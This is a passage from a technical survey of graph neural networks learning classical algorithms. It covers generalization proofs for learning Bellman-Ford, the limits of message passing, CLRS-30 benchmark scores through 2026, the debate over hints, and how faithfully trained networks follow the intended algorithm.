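| Six rounds, L1 penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

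Even without a penalty, the network did about as well over two rounds on 1,000 nodes as on 100, so the min aggregator probably accounts for much of the size generalization. The penalty helped more when the network ran repeatedly, because small errors could build up. The benefit also depended on the network's design. When the first layer passed on one number per node instead of eight, the two-round errors on 100 nodes were 0.017 with the penalty and 0.030 without it.

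In an experiment with one layer and one round, networks trained with and without the L1 penalty reached the same training error, 0.002, but the test error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. Training error alone therefore gives little information about how such a network will perform on other graphs. The penalized loss is more useful because its minimum is known in advance to be $\eta S$, so anyone can compute the loss after training and check whether the theorem applies. According to Nerem and colleagues, the networks trained with the penalty met the theorem's condition. The weights of the two-round network also approached the sparse solution, including a scaling factor in the first layer that the second layer reversed.

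### Covering all graphs with a finite training set

The counting argument is specific to Bellman-Ford. Nerem and Wang, who co-wrote that proof, looked for a more general one with Wittig, Vasileiou and other colleagues in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*. They start from the idea that if neither the target nor the network can change quickly, a network that is right at enough points must be nearly right everywhere.

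Suppose every possible input lies within distance $r$ of some training input. Let $B$ be the fastest rate at which the target changes with distance, and $B'$ an upper bound on the same rate for the trained network. Then for any input $x$ with nearest training input $x_i$,

$$\text{error at } x \;\le\; (B + B')\,r + \text{error at } x_i.$$

The error at $x_i$ is small if the training loss is small. The loss includes the penalty $\eta \max(0, B' - B)$ to control $B'$. For a plain feed-forward network, $B'$ can be the product of the norms of its weight matrices, which is easy to compute.

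Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope at most 1, and the error must stay below 0.3 everywhere. The theorem's formula gives a radius of $r = 0.3/12 = 0.025$. Twenty evenly spaced points cover the interval at that radius, and with $\eta = 1$, a loss below 0.005 is enough to guarantee the error bound.

Graphs are harder to cover because there are infinitely many and they have no maximum size. The argument works if two nodes count as close whenever they receive similar messages over $K$ rounds, even if their graphs differ greatly in size. With a mean aggregator, for example, a node with 5 neighbours of value 0 and 5 of value 1 receives the same message as a node with 500 of each. With a minimum or maximum, the number of neighbours sharing a value does not matter. Wittig and colleagues proved that finitely many graphs can cover all the others if the network uses a mean, minimum,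 maximum or normalized sum and its input features stay within a bounded range.

The theorem therefore applies to $K$ rounds of Bellman-Ford. It also applies to the knapsack problem, written as a shortest-path problem. Each item takes one round, so a fixed network can handle any capacity but only a bounded number of items. The same reasoning extends to other dynamic programs that can be written as shortest-path problems, such as edit distance between two strings.

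Wittig and colleagues' other main example is a truncated form of PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. Each round computes

$$r_u \leftarrow (1-\xi) + \frac{\xi}{\deg(u)} \sum_{v \in N(u)} w_{uv}\, r_v,$$

where $\deg(u)$ is the total weight of the node's edges and $\xi$ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. Stopping after $K$ rounds leaves an error of at most $\xi^K$, whatever the size of the graph. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring this below 0.01. The bound is useful because it shows how a network with a fixed number of rounds can approximate an algorithm that has no fixed stopping point.

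As a version of PageRank, however, the formula is trivial. All values start at 1, and the sum divided by $\deg(u)$ is a weighted average, so every value stays at 1. Standard PageRank divides each neighbour's value by the neighbour's own degree, which is why heavily linked pages score higher. With that change and the same constant term $1-\xi$, the score of a star's centre grows without limit as the star gains leaves. A function that changes at a bounded rate cannot grow without limit on a space that finitely many points cover, so the theorem does not apply to this version.

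The general theorem also does not give the training set. Finding one requires computing a cover of the space of graphs, which Wittig and colleagues note can be computationally intensive.

### A training set of K + 1 paths

For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues give an explicit training set that is smaller than Nerem and colleagues'. It has $K+1$ paths with $K$ edges each. For $K = 2$, the three paths are as follows, where $x$ is a large number:

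| Path | Source's starting value | First edge | Second edge | Correct value at the last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| 2 | 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | $x$ | $x$ |

Each path tests whether the network passes one quantity on unchanged. But the correct answer is always $x$, so a network that ignores its input and outputs $x$ would fit the data perfectly. The penalty has to rule out this solution. Gradient descent can minimize the penalty, which is a weighted sum of the absolute values of all parameters. Weights in later layers count more because they affect more of the path. For example, in the two-round network with one-layer MLPs, the last update weight multiplies the starting value and both edge weights, so it counts three times.

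If the loss is within $\epsilon \le \tfrac12$ of its minimum, the output for a node at $K$-round distance $d$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon(d+1)$, on every graph. The conditions on $\eta$ and $x$ are severe:

$$\eta \ge 2K e^{m(K^2+3K)}, \qquad x \ge 4mKN\eta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. With one-layer MLPs and only the $K+1$ paths for training, $K = 2$ requires $\eta$ to be at least about 88,000 and $x$ at least 2.1 million. For $K = 3$, the minimum values are about 394 million and 19 billion.

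The exponential term comes from the biases. Later weights can multiply a small bias in an early layer until it accounts for much of the output, and the proof allows for the worst such case. The long edges are needed so that mistakes on the training paths raise the loss enough to keep the weights near 1, even though the penalty pulls every weight towards zero. Wittig and colleagues also proved a version for networks without biases, in which $\eta$ doesn't have to grow exponentially. For networks with biases, they outline a way to avoid the exponential growth by training on two copies of the path set, with edge lengths $x$ and $2x$.

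This theorem also requires exactly $K$ layers and a single number per message. If messages had two coordinates, the aggregator would take the minimum of each coordinate separately. The messages (1, 5) and (5, 1) would become (1, 1), which might represent a shorter path than either neighbour offers. Nerem and colleagues can allow messages with several coordinates because their penalty on the number of non-zero parameters leaves only one coordinate in use. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one more training graph, with many competing routes of equal length, would remove the restriction from their theorem.

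They trained networks on two or three rounds of Bellman-Ford and tested them on graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes. They compared their penalty with two standard ones, the plain L1 penalty and an L2 penalty, which uses squares instead of absolute values. The table shows the average test error over three training runs.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 (from the theorem) | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
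| Plain L1 | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| L2 | 0.0336 | 0.0343 | 0.0369 |

Error did not grow with graph size under either L1 penalty. The L2 results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation exceeded the average. All these runs used $\eta = 0.1$, far below the 88,000 that the theorem for networks with biases requires. The good results therefore suggest that the exponential condition is needed only for the proof. As in the extrapolation experiments of Xu and colleagues, the test graphs had more nodes but did not require more rounds.

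### What message passing cannot compute

Wittig and colleagues also identify tasks for which no training method would help, because the network cannot represent the answer. One is computing shortest paths when nothing in the input marks the source. In a cycle of four nodes with edges of equal weight, every node receives the same messages in every round, so all four get the same output, even though their correct distances are 0, 1, 2 and 1. In an experiment, networks without a marked source had errors between 0.82 and 0.99, while otherwise comparable networks with a marked source had errors below 0.004.

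Standard message passing also cannot compute the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes with the least total weight. Two six-node graphs show why. In both, every pair of nodes shares an edge of weight 1 or 2. The edges of weight 1 form a single ring of six nodes in the first graph and two separate triangles in the second. Every node has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 2, so message passing produces identical results for both graphs. But the minimum spanning tree of the first graph has five edges of weight 1, for a total of 5, while that of the second needs one edge of weight 2 to join the triangles, for a total of 6.

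Marking a single node is not enough for spanning trees in general. Wittig and colleagues show that a network can approximate the tree's cost if it is run once for each node, with that node marked, and the results are combined. This takes more computation.

Unnormalized sums cause a different problem, because the network can represent the function but the covering theorem does not apply. A network that sums its messages can easily compute a node's degree, which has no upper limit. Different degrees differ by at least 1, so if the degree can change by at most $B$ times the distance between inputs, nodes with different degrees are at least $1/B$ apart. At any covering radius smaller than $1/B$, each degree needs its own training graph, so no finite training set is enough.

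This does not rule out such networks learning the degree. In the maximum-degree theorem of Xu and colleagues, the network counts neighbours with an unnormalized sum, and four small trees are enough to train it. A finite cover is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary.

### Exact execution from local instructions

The theorems so far assume a network whose loss is already near the minimum. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* notes that they do not guarantee that gradient descent will reach such a loss. Its own theorem covers training but requires much more detailed training data.

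In this approach, the MLPs learn from examples that each contain one instruction for a single node, such as which bits to write when a certain part of the node's memory contains a certain pattern. The training set contains no graphs. After training, the MLPs run at every node of a graph, and the step function mentioned earlier keeps small errors in their averaged output from accumulating.

Nodes communicate through numbered slots. Each node has an ID that no other node within two edges shares, and it writes its message only into the slot with that number. All neighbours of a node are within two edges of one another, so their messages never collide. If no node has more than $D$ neighbours, $D^2 + 1$ slots are enough, so 17 are enough when $D = 4$. The network can run Bellman-Ford exactly even though its aggregator is a sum, because at most one neighbour writes to each slot. The sum therefore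 copies the messages unchanged, and the learned instructions compare them.

The theorem covers every algorithm in which nodes use limited memory and exchange messages with their neighbours for a limited number of rounds, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford. The training set grows linearly with the size of a node's state and messages and quadratically with $D$. With a large enough group of MLPs, the network executes the whole algorithm without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

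The guarantee relies on infinitely wide MLPs, for which theory can predict the outcome of gradient descent. It also requires finite-precision numbers, a limit on the number of neighbours and, for some algorithms, a limit on the number of nodes. Most importantly, someone has to write out the algorithm as a list of instructions. Nerem and colleagues' networks are trained only on distances after $K$ rounds and have to find the steps between them. The exact-execution approach trains on the steps themselves, so its theorem shows only that a network can reliably carry out an algorithm that is already known.

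*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives guarantees for distillation, in which a simpler model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a trained network. The guarantees assume that the trained network is already aligned with an algorithm, and leave open whether ordinary training would produce such a network.

### From a small loss to ordinary training

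No one has yet proved that gradient descent on a network of ordinary size reaches the minimum that the proofs by Nerem and colleagues and by Wittig and colleagues require. A loss with a sparsity penalty can have many local minima, and Nerem and colleagues train with a different penalty from the one they analyse. Their experiments show that gradient descent can succeed, but only for networks that learn one or two rounds from specially chosen graphs.

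The choice of graphs is just as important. Random graphs would be unlikely to include two parallel rows joined by edges of weight exactly 0 and 1. Nerem and colleagues allow other graphs in the training set as long as it also contains the special ones, but every extra node weakens the guarantee. If $M$ becomes ten times larger, the loss has to be ten times closer to its minimum to guarantee the same accuracy. Someone who already knows Bellman-Ford can design the right graphs by asking which mistakes a network could make, but they would not have that guide for an unknown algorithm.

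The number of rounds is also fixed, so the guarantee covers graphs of any size but not paths of any length. A network trained for $K$ rounds finds only paths with at most $K$ edges, and longer paths require running it repeatedly. In the worst case, the relative errors compound. If a two-round network overestimates distances by up to 1% each time, a distance could be about 64% too large after 50 runs, which is enough for paths of 100 edges. In the six-round experiment, errors with the L1 penalty stayed about as small as over two rounds, but without the penalty they at least tripled.

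### Why the proofs do not extend to generic networks

Nerem and colleagues' proof works because the sparsest network that fits the training graphs implements Bellman-Ford. This depends on the architecture, which already takes a minimum over neighbours and uses the same weights at every node, so six non-zero weights are enough to run two rounds of the algorithm on a graph of any size.

The same penalty would harm an MLP with a separate input for each possible edge. If the training graphs have 8 nodes but the input has room for 24, the weights for the unused positions add to the penalty without reducing the error. These weights are therefore zero at the minimum of the loss, and the network ignores the extra nodes in larger test graphs, so a near-minimal loss would guarantee failure on those graphs.

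A transformer shares its weights across tokens, but standard attention takes a weighted average instead of a minimum, and additional tokens dilute that average. The sparsest transformer that fits a few short paths may compute a function other than Bellman-Ford, and none of these proofs identifies that function. Wittig and colleagues' covering argument depends less on the particular algorithm, but applying it to a transformer would require finding a suitable distance between inputs of all lengths and showing that finitely many inputs cover the rest.

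None of this rules out a transformer learning a correct shortest-path algorithm. Nerem and colleagues suggest that similar guarantees might exist for transformers and recurrent networks, but leave the question open.

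## The CLRS benchmark and what its scores show

The proofs about Bellman-Ford cover a few rounds of one algorithm, learned from specially chosen graphs. To compare networks across many algorithms, researchers mostly use CLRS-30. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) took its 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and its name from the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the book. Earlier papers had mostly generated their own data, which made their results hard to compare.

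### Thirty algorithms out of 94

Veličković and colleagues considered 94 algorithms and data structures from the textbook. They dropped NP-hard problems because they could not reliably generate correct answers for large inputs, and algorithms that output numbers because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. They also dropped standalone data structures, since these don't solve a task by themselves, and algorithms such as merge sort that need extra memory not tied to any particular input object. They kept shortest-path algorithms because a network can output each node's predecessor on the path, with the distances treated only as intermediate results.

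The benchmark has twelve graph algorithms, four for sorting, three each for searching, geometry and dynamic programming, two greedy algorithms, two for string matching, and one classed as divide and conquer. The dynamic-programming algorithms are matrix-chain multiplication, longest common subsequence and optimal search trees. Bellman-Ford and Floyd-Warshall are also dynamic programs, but the benchmark lists them under graphs.

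The benchmark represents every input as a set of nodes, with one node for each element of a list or character of a string. Information can belong to a node, a pair of nodes or the whole graph, and can be a number, a category, a mark or a pointer to a node. For matrix chains, the benchmark stores the table of subproblems on pairs of nodes. Each node also has a position between 0 and 1, which records its place in a list and breaks ties. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that this format favours graph networks, though researchers can convert it for other architectures, as CLRS-Text later did for language models.

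### Insertion sort as a series of hints

Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and moves each element into its place among those before it. If the elements changed places, the network would have to output numbers. The benchmark therefore leaves every number on its own node and records the order with pointers. Each node points to its predecessor in the list, and the first node points to itself. For the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the pointers change as follows:

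| Step | Order of the list | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | itself | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | itself | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Insert 4 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | itself | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Insert 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | itself | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Insert 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | itself |

These rows are hints, and two other hints mark the element being inserted and the slot where it goes. The textbook program moves an element back one position at a time, but the benchmark skips those moves because a network whose nodes all communicate can find the slot in one round. In general, Veličković and colleagues tried to make each hint predictable from the previous ones with a single round of message passing. Each insertion changes at most three pointers, so the network has to copy the rest unchanged.

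All four sorting algorithms in the benchmark give the same output for the same list, and only their hints tell them apart.

### Encode, process, decode

The networks that Veličković and colleagues tested share one design. In each round, an encoder turns the inputs and current hints into vectors, a processor passes messages once, and a decoder predicts the next hints, which become part of the next round's input. After the last round, the decoder produces the answer. The encoder is a set of linear layers, so most of the computation happens in the processor. Most later papers changed only the processor.

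The training loss counted errors in the hints as well as in the answer. At each training step, the network received the true hints with probability one half and its own predictions otherwise, a technique called teacher forcing. At test time it had only its own predictions. But it ran for as many rounds as the real algorithm had hints, so it did not need to learn when to stop.

For each algorithm, the benchmark provides 1,000 training runs on inputs with 16 nodes and 32 test runs on inputs with 64. Graphs are random, with a fixed probability for each edge, and numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The score is the micro-F1, which for pointers is the percentage that the network predicts correctly. The benchmark measures how well a network generalizes to larger inputs. Because the number of training runs is fixed, it does not measure how accuracy grows with the number of examples, which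 is the subject of the original theorem about algorithmic alignment.

### The scores of 2022

Veličković and colleagues compared five processors. In their version of Deep Sets, each node receives information only from itself. The graph attention network weights messages by attention, and the message-passing network takes the maximum of the messages. The pointer graph network also takes a maximum but sends messages only along connections that appear in the inputs or hints. The memory network treats edges as stored items that nodes look up. A sum aggregator did worse than the maximum on every task, which is consistent with the earlier results on extrapolation.

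| Class (number of algorithms) | Deep Sets | Graph attention | Memory network | Message passing | Pointer graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs (12) | 37.7% | 46.8% | 24.1% | 62.8% | 60.3% |
| Sorting (4) | 39.6% | 14.4% | 71.5% | 11.8% | 15.5% |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 66.1% | 67.2% | 67.9% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| Searching (3) | 43.8% | 37.4% | 34.4% | 41.2% | 56.1% |
| Geometry (3) | 64.1% | 73.3% | 45.1% | 73.1% | 61.2% |
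| Greedy (2) | 75.5% | 79.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| Strings (2) | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 12.5% | 24.4% | 13.1% | 20.3% | 65.2% |
| Average over classes | 42.7% | 43.2% | 38.9% | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| Average over algorithms | 43.4% | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

The message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly every task when tested on new inputs with 16 nodes. Its score on finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal would disconnect a graph, fell from 100% at 16 nodes to 51% at 64.

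Among the best models, the pointer graph network leads the message-passing network by 5.9 points when scores are averaged over classes, but by only 1.3 when they are averaged over algorithms. Almost all of the 5.9-point lead comes from the single algorithm in the divide-and-conquer class, which counts for an eighth of the class average.

### A dynamic-programming class that doesn't favour graph networks

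On dynamic programming, Deep Sets scored slightly higher than the message-passing network, although its nodes exchange no messages at all. This is awkward for the claim that graph networks suit dynamic programming. The scores for individual algorithms, including the dynamic programs and related shortest-path algorithms that the benchmark lists under graphs, help to explain it:

| Algorithm | One answer per | Deep Sets | Message passing |
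|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | node | 51.3% | 92.0% |
| Dijkstra | node | 36.1% | 91.5% |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | node | 73.2% | 96.2% |
| Floyd-Warshall | pair | 7.2% | 26.7% |
| Matrix-chain order | pair | 78.4% | 79.8% |
| Longest common subsequence | pair | 50.1% | 53.2% |
| Optimal search tree | pair | 69.7% | 62.2% |

Message passing has a large advantage on the algorithms that keep one answer per node. As the theory predicts, it has almost no advantage on the three tasks in the benchmark's official dynamic programming class, whose subproblems are pairs of positions. The broad claim that graph networks suit dynamic programs therefore fails on this benchmark, but the results are consistent with the narrower claim that they suit dynamic programs whose subproblems are the nodes of the graph.

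This explains why the message-passing network did not score higher than the other network, but not why both scored so high. Simple rules may get many of the answers right. In matrix-chain multiplication, splitting the chain where the shared dimension is smallest is often best. In the benchmark's worked example, the matrices are 10 × 30, 30 × 5 and 5 × 60. Splitting at 5 needs 4,500 multiplications, while splitting at 30 needs 27,000. A decoder that scores every possible split and picks the highest could apply this rule without any messages between nodes. A score near 80% on this task is therefore weak evidence that a network combines the answers to subproblems.

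### The generalist learner

Later in 2022, *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* raised the average over classes from 50.8% to 74.1%. The network includes the triple messages described earlier and a gate that leaves a node's vector unchanged by default. Ibarz and colleagues also changed the training in several ways:

- They removed teacher forcing, so the network always had to work from its own predicted hints.
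- They generated new training inputs continuously, with up to 16 nodes and varying numbers of edges.
- They replaced the evenly spaced positions with random ones in the same order, so that the network could not memorize them.
- For sorting, they used a decoder that pushes the output towards a valid ordering, in which no two elements share a predecessor.

Ibarz and colleagues cite algorithmic alignment as the main motivation for their changes, and the score on dynamic programming rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. But if triple messages were the main cause of the overall gains, that class should have benefited most. Its error fell by 39%, less than the 47% fall in the average error over all classes. When the researchers removed the improvements one by one from a network trained on all the tasks, teacher forcing, a part of training unrelated to the match between network and algorithm, had the largest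 effect.

The paper's title refers to a second experiment, in which one processor with a single set of weights learned all 30 algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. On average, this network matched the specialists trained on one algorithm each, but it needed somewhat different training. The gate, which helped the specialists, made the generalist worse. Cutting the runs into segments of 16 steps raised the generalist's average score considerably and lowered the score only on Bellman-Ford. Segmenting changes, among other things, how much the hints count relative to the final answers, so this balance evidently matters.

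### Scores up to November 2026

The table averages over algorithms, so its figures differ from the class averages above. It includes G-ForgetNet, a 2024 model by Bohde and colleagues that discards its vectors after every round and works only from the input and the predicted hints.

| Model | Dynamic programming | All 30 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer graph network (2022) | 70.6% | 52.3% |
| Ibarz and colleagues (2022) | 82.0% | 80.0% |
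| G-ForgetNet (2024) | 86.7% | 82.9% |
| Auxiliary reconstruction (2026) | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Auxiliary reconstruction with masking (2026) | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| FloydNet (2026) | 90.0% | 96.6% |

Scores on dynamic programming were well above the benchmark average in 2022 but well below it by 2026. Networks that store a vector for each pair of nodes have raised these scores, as the theory predicts, but scores on other classes have risen much more. FloydNet, the pair-based network of Yu and colleagues, scores 100% on sorting and 99.7% on strings. The best 2022 baseline scored 3.2% on strings.

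*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the highest averages. Its network also keeps a vector for every pair $(i,j)$ and updates it using every possible third item $k$. It applies one learned yes-or-no test to $(i,k)$ and another to $(k,j)$. Half of its channels count the items that pass both tests, and output only which of two counts is larger or whether they are equal. The other half keep the strength of the best item as a real number. Without hints, the average is 97.04% with one network per algorithm and 97.20% with a single network trained on all 30.

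Mohsenvand reports a higher average, 97.98%, from choosing between two versions of the network for each task. Theory guided the choices, but some were made after the results were known. With all the choices as originally registered, the average is 94.77%. The single network's 97.20% is therefore the better measure of current performance.

One of the largest remaining errors is on optimal search trees, a dynamic program. When Mohsenvand gave the network the correct recurrence as a fixed program and trained only the parts around it, the network solved the task exactly. When the network had to learn the program's tests from a random start, it reached 74.6%. A plain search through 219,672 short programs found the recurrence in three seconds from 200 small inputs, though Mohsenvand had designed the list knowing that it contained the answer. The training inputs are therefore enough to identify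 the right program in that list, and the network can run it, but gradient descent did not find it.

On strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another, the problem was the training data. Small random graphs rarely contain components that other components can enter at several nodes. Adding hand-designed graphs with many such entry points raised the score of one version of the network from 90.0% to 98.2%. Mohsenvand also automated the search for useful graphs by changing small graphs one edge at a time and keeping those on which several trained networks disagreed, which raised the score to 97.1%. Automating the search partly addresses a weakness of the Bellman-Ford proofs, which need someone to design the right training graphs, but the labels still come from the known algorithm. Networks trained with the hand-designed graphs also scored higher on larger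 inputs, with 87.4% against 80.0% at 128 nodes.

### Do hints teach the algorithm or restrict the network?

Veličković and colleagues considered hints fundamental to progress because a small set of inputs and answers may not determine which algorithm produced them, and for sorting, no number of answers can. But hints may also force a parallel network through a slow sequential procedure. In a sorted list, each element's predecessor is the largest of the elements smaller than it. A network that connects all nodes and takes a maximum could find every predecessor in one round, but the insertion-sort hints for a 16-element list require 15 rounds.

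In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found signs that a network takes such a faster route even when it trains on hints. They trained the official baseline on insertion sort and tracked the two parts of the loss separately. The error in the answers fell quickly, while the error in the hints barely moved. They then applied the final-answer decoder to the network's vectors after every round, using 64 lists of 16 elements. After four rounds, the decoder already produced a correctly sorted list for half of them. Insertion sort itself did not finish any of these lists before step 14.

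The loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the usual number, so longer training might have improved the hints. The early answers are still strong evidence that the network was not carrying out insertion sort step by step, though they do not show which method it used.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova showed in 2023 that these networks can learn without hints. According to Mohsenvand, their network fed back its own state for every edge from one round to the next, along with the vectors it already carried. This let it store intermediate results, though the training did not specify what those results should be.

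Yu and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training FloydNet both with and without hints. It did better without hints on most tasks, and also on inputs of up to 256 nodes. Yet ten of its 30 published scores come from runs with hints, and Mohsenvand calculates that FloydNet's average without any hints is 94.8% instead of 96.6%. This difference does not show that hints help in general, because the higher average comes partly from choosing the better version for individual tasks.

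Other designs depend much more on hints. A later model by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, which restricts each node to a few discrete states, solved several graph tasks perfectly when trained with hints. Mohsenvand reports that when trained without hints, the model labelled only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

In *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of hints. They added a second decoder that has to recover the current hints from the encoder's output, so that the encoder can't discard them. In another version, they hid some of the hints and trained the network to fill them in from the others. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must still be open.

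Adding reconstruction to the triple-message network of Ibarz and colleagues raised the average from 83.6% to 87.1%, and hiding hints raised it to 88.4%. Depth-first search improved from about 60% to nearly 100%. The 88.4% average is somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried five proportions of hidden hints and reported the best result. They also replaced the linear encoder with one that passes messages. With the old encoder, reconstruction brought only marginal gains on some tasks, so the improvement also depends on the new encoder. On dynamic programming, the gain was 1.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

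The best networks without hints score almost nine points higher than this, but they also differ in architecture and training. The evidence still shows that a network can reach a high score without hints, and that including hints in the loss does not ensure that the network follows the intended steps.

### Shallow graphs and small test sets

A high score may not show that a network can carry out long computations. Mohsenvand found that in the official Bellman-Ford test, the longest shortest path in each graph has only four to seven edges, because random graphs with many edges have short paths, even with 64 nodes. The 16-node training graphs can require paths of up to 15 edges, so the test graphs are larger but not deeper. A network that works only up to a limited depth can therefore score as well as one that works at any depth. Deep Sets scored 98.6% on breadth-first search in 2022 without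 passing any messages between nodes, which suggests that the breadth-first search test requires little communication between them.

Mohsenvand tested the difference on a map of 250 towns whose farthest town lies 63 roads from the start. Three networks of the kind that averages 97% on CLRS-30, each trained separately on Bellman-Ford, identified the correct predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns after 71 rounds. All their mistakes were on towns at least 27 roads from the start. A second version of the network, which compares numbers but doesn't store them in its vectors, got all 250 right in each of three runs. However, this version didn't have to learn the algorithm's central step, adding two distances and taking the minimum, because that operation is built in.

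Averages can also hide failures on deep graphs. On chain-shaped graphs with 64 nodes, a network trained on eleven of the hardest tasks scored 50.9% on Bellman-Ford. But 49% of the nodes in these graphs cannot be reached from the source. The correct answer for each of those nodes is to point to itself, so the network may have found hardly any real paths.

The benchmark also has the weakness of scoring each node separately, although one wrong pointer can make a path useless. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* notes that existing methods have high node accuracy but poor whole-graph accuracy on Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm. In *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023), a rerun of the network of Ibarz and colleagues scored 98.7% on Bellman-Ford. If each of 64 pointers were independently right with that probability, all 64 would be right on 43% of graphs. Real errors tend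 to occur together, so the true figure would be higher.

Each algorithm has 32 test inputs, so one graph changes a whole-graph score by about 3 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs. In the same rerun, the score on articulation points averaged 68% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. Overall averages also differ between comparisons. The triple-message network averages 80.0% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues and 83.6% in the one by Huang and colleagues, a gap as large as the gain from reconstruction.

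At the top of the ranking, the score on one algorithm can make a visible difference. Mohsenvand's single network for all tasks scored 76%, 91% and 71% on depth-first search in three runs. This 20-point range changes the network's overall average by 0.65 points, more than its 0.56-point lead over FloydNet. All three runs had a higher average than FloydNet, but differences this small are weak evidence about which architecture fits algorithms better in general.

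Minder, Grötschla and colleagues introduced SALSA-CLRS in 2023 as a successor to CLRS-30 designed for sparse graphs and larger inputs. Sparse graphs tend to have longer shortest paths, so they can test longer computations. They also require fewer messages if nodes send them only to their neighbours. Most CLRS-30 processors connect every node to every other, which takes a million messages per round for 1,000 nodes, but if each node has four neighbours, 4,000 are enough. Sending messages only between neighbours suits algorithms such as Bellman-Ford but is a poor fit for sorting or matrix chains. Large graphs are also a problem for the networks that now lead on CLRS-30, because they process every combination of three nodes, and 1,000 nodes have a billion combinations.

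## When a well-matched network still learns a different algorithm

Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a network on insertion sort. Its structure allowed it to follow its hints, but it often reached the sorted order long before insertion sort would have finished. A network can therefore have a matching architecture and produce correct answers without carrying out the intended steps.

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call one part of this problem the algorithmic alignment gap. A designer can build a network around an algorithm, but ordinary training may move the weights to values with no clear relation to that algorithm. An explanation based on the architecture alone applies equally to every setting of the weights, so it cannot explain what a particular trained network computes.

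In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) distinguish the effectiveness of the trained weights from their faithfulness. Effectiveness is the accuracy of the answers, and faithfulness is how closely the internal steps match those of the algorithm. To measure both, they compared trained networks with networks whose weights they had set directly.

### Writing an algorithm directly into the weights

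Neural compilation translates a program into network weights without training. Saldyt and Kambhampati applied it to a graph attention network. In their version of Bellman-Ford, a node's vector has four entries: its distance, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own ID. The attention scores are the route lengths multiplied by a large negative number, so nearly all the weight goes to the shortest route. If a node has routes of length 8, 6 and 7, multiplying by -10 gives the shortest route more than 99.99% of the weight, while multiplying by -1 gives it only 67%. For breadth-first search, the attention selects the reached neighbour with the lowest ID.

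The architecture can express either algorithm with about 500 weights, though Saldyt and Kambhampati modified it slightly for Bellman-Ford. In the standard network, edge weights affect only the attention scores, not the values a node receives, so there is no natural place to add an edge weight to a distance. They added a connection that provides one.

They then trained standard networks at least 128 times per algorithm and tested them on graphs larger than the training graphs. The table shows average accuracy.

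| Training | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hints | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Longer hints, one neighbour at a time | 92.9% | – | – |
| Fewer kinds of hint | – | – | 11.7% |
| No hints | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

On graphs of the training size, networks scored about 99% even on depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati list compiled programs only for the other two algorithms, so it is less clear whether this architecture can express depth-first search on graphs of any size.

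Even accurate networks were not very faithful to the algorithm. Their hint predictions and attention weights resembled the algorithm's for the first few steps and then diverged, and neither measure of faithfulness was closely related to accuracy. Networks trained without hints did at least as well as those trained with them, although some runs with different training settings lowered the averages for networks trained with hints.

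Hint predictions and attention weights are imperfect measures, because a network might keep track of reached nodes in a form that the hint decoder cannot read. Saldyt and Kambhampati acknowledge this possibility for breadth-first search. For Bellman-Ford, they suspect that the standard network passes edge weights through its attention scores or that the decoder does the addition. Adding the extra connection for edge weights raised average accuracy from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run improved by only half a percentage point.

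Other experiments show more directly that training has trouble finding the compiled solution. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained the 500-weight network from 1,024 random starting points. On Bellman-Ford, the best run reached 59% accuracy with the standard architecture and 89% with the modified one, although a perfect setting of the weights exists. When they started training from the compiled weights, average accuracy fell to about 81%, with large differences between runs.

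### Do graph networks favour parallel algorithms?

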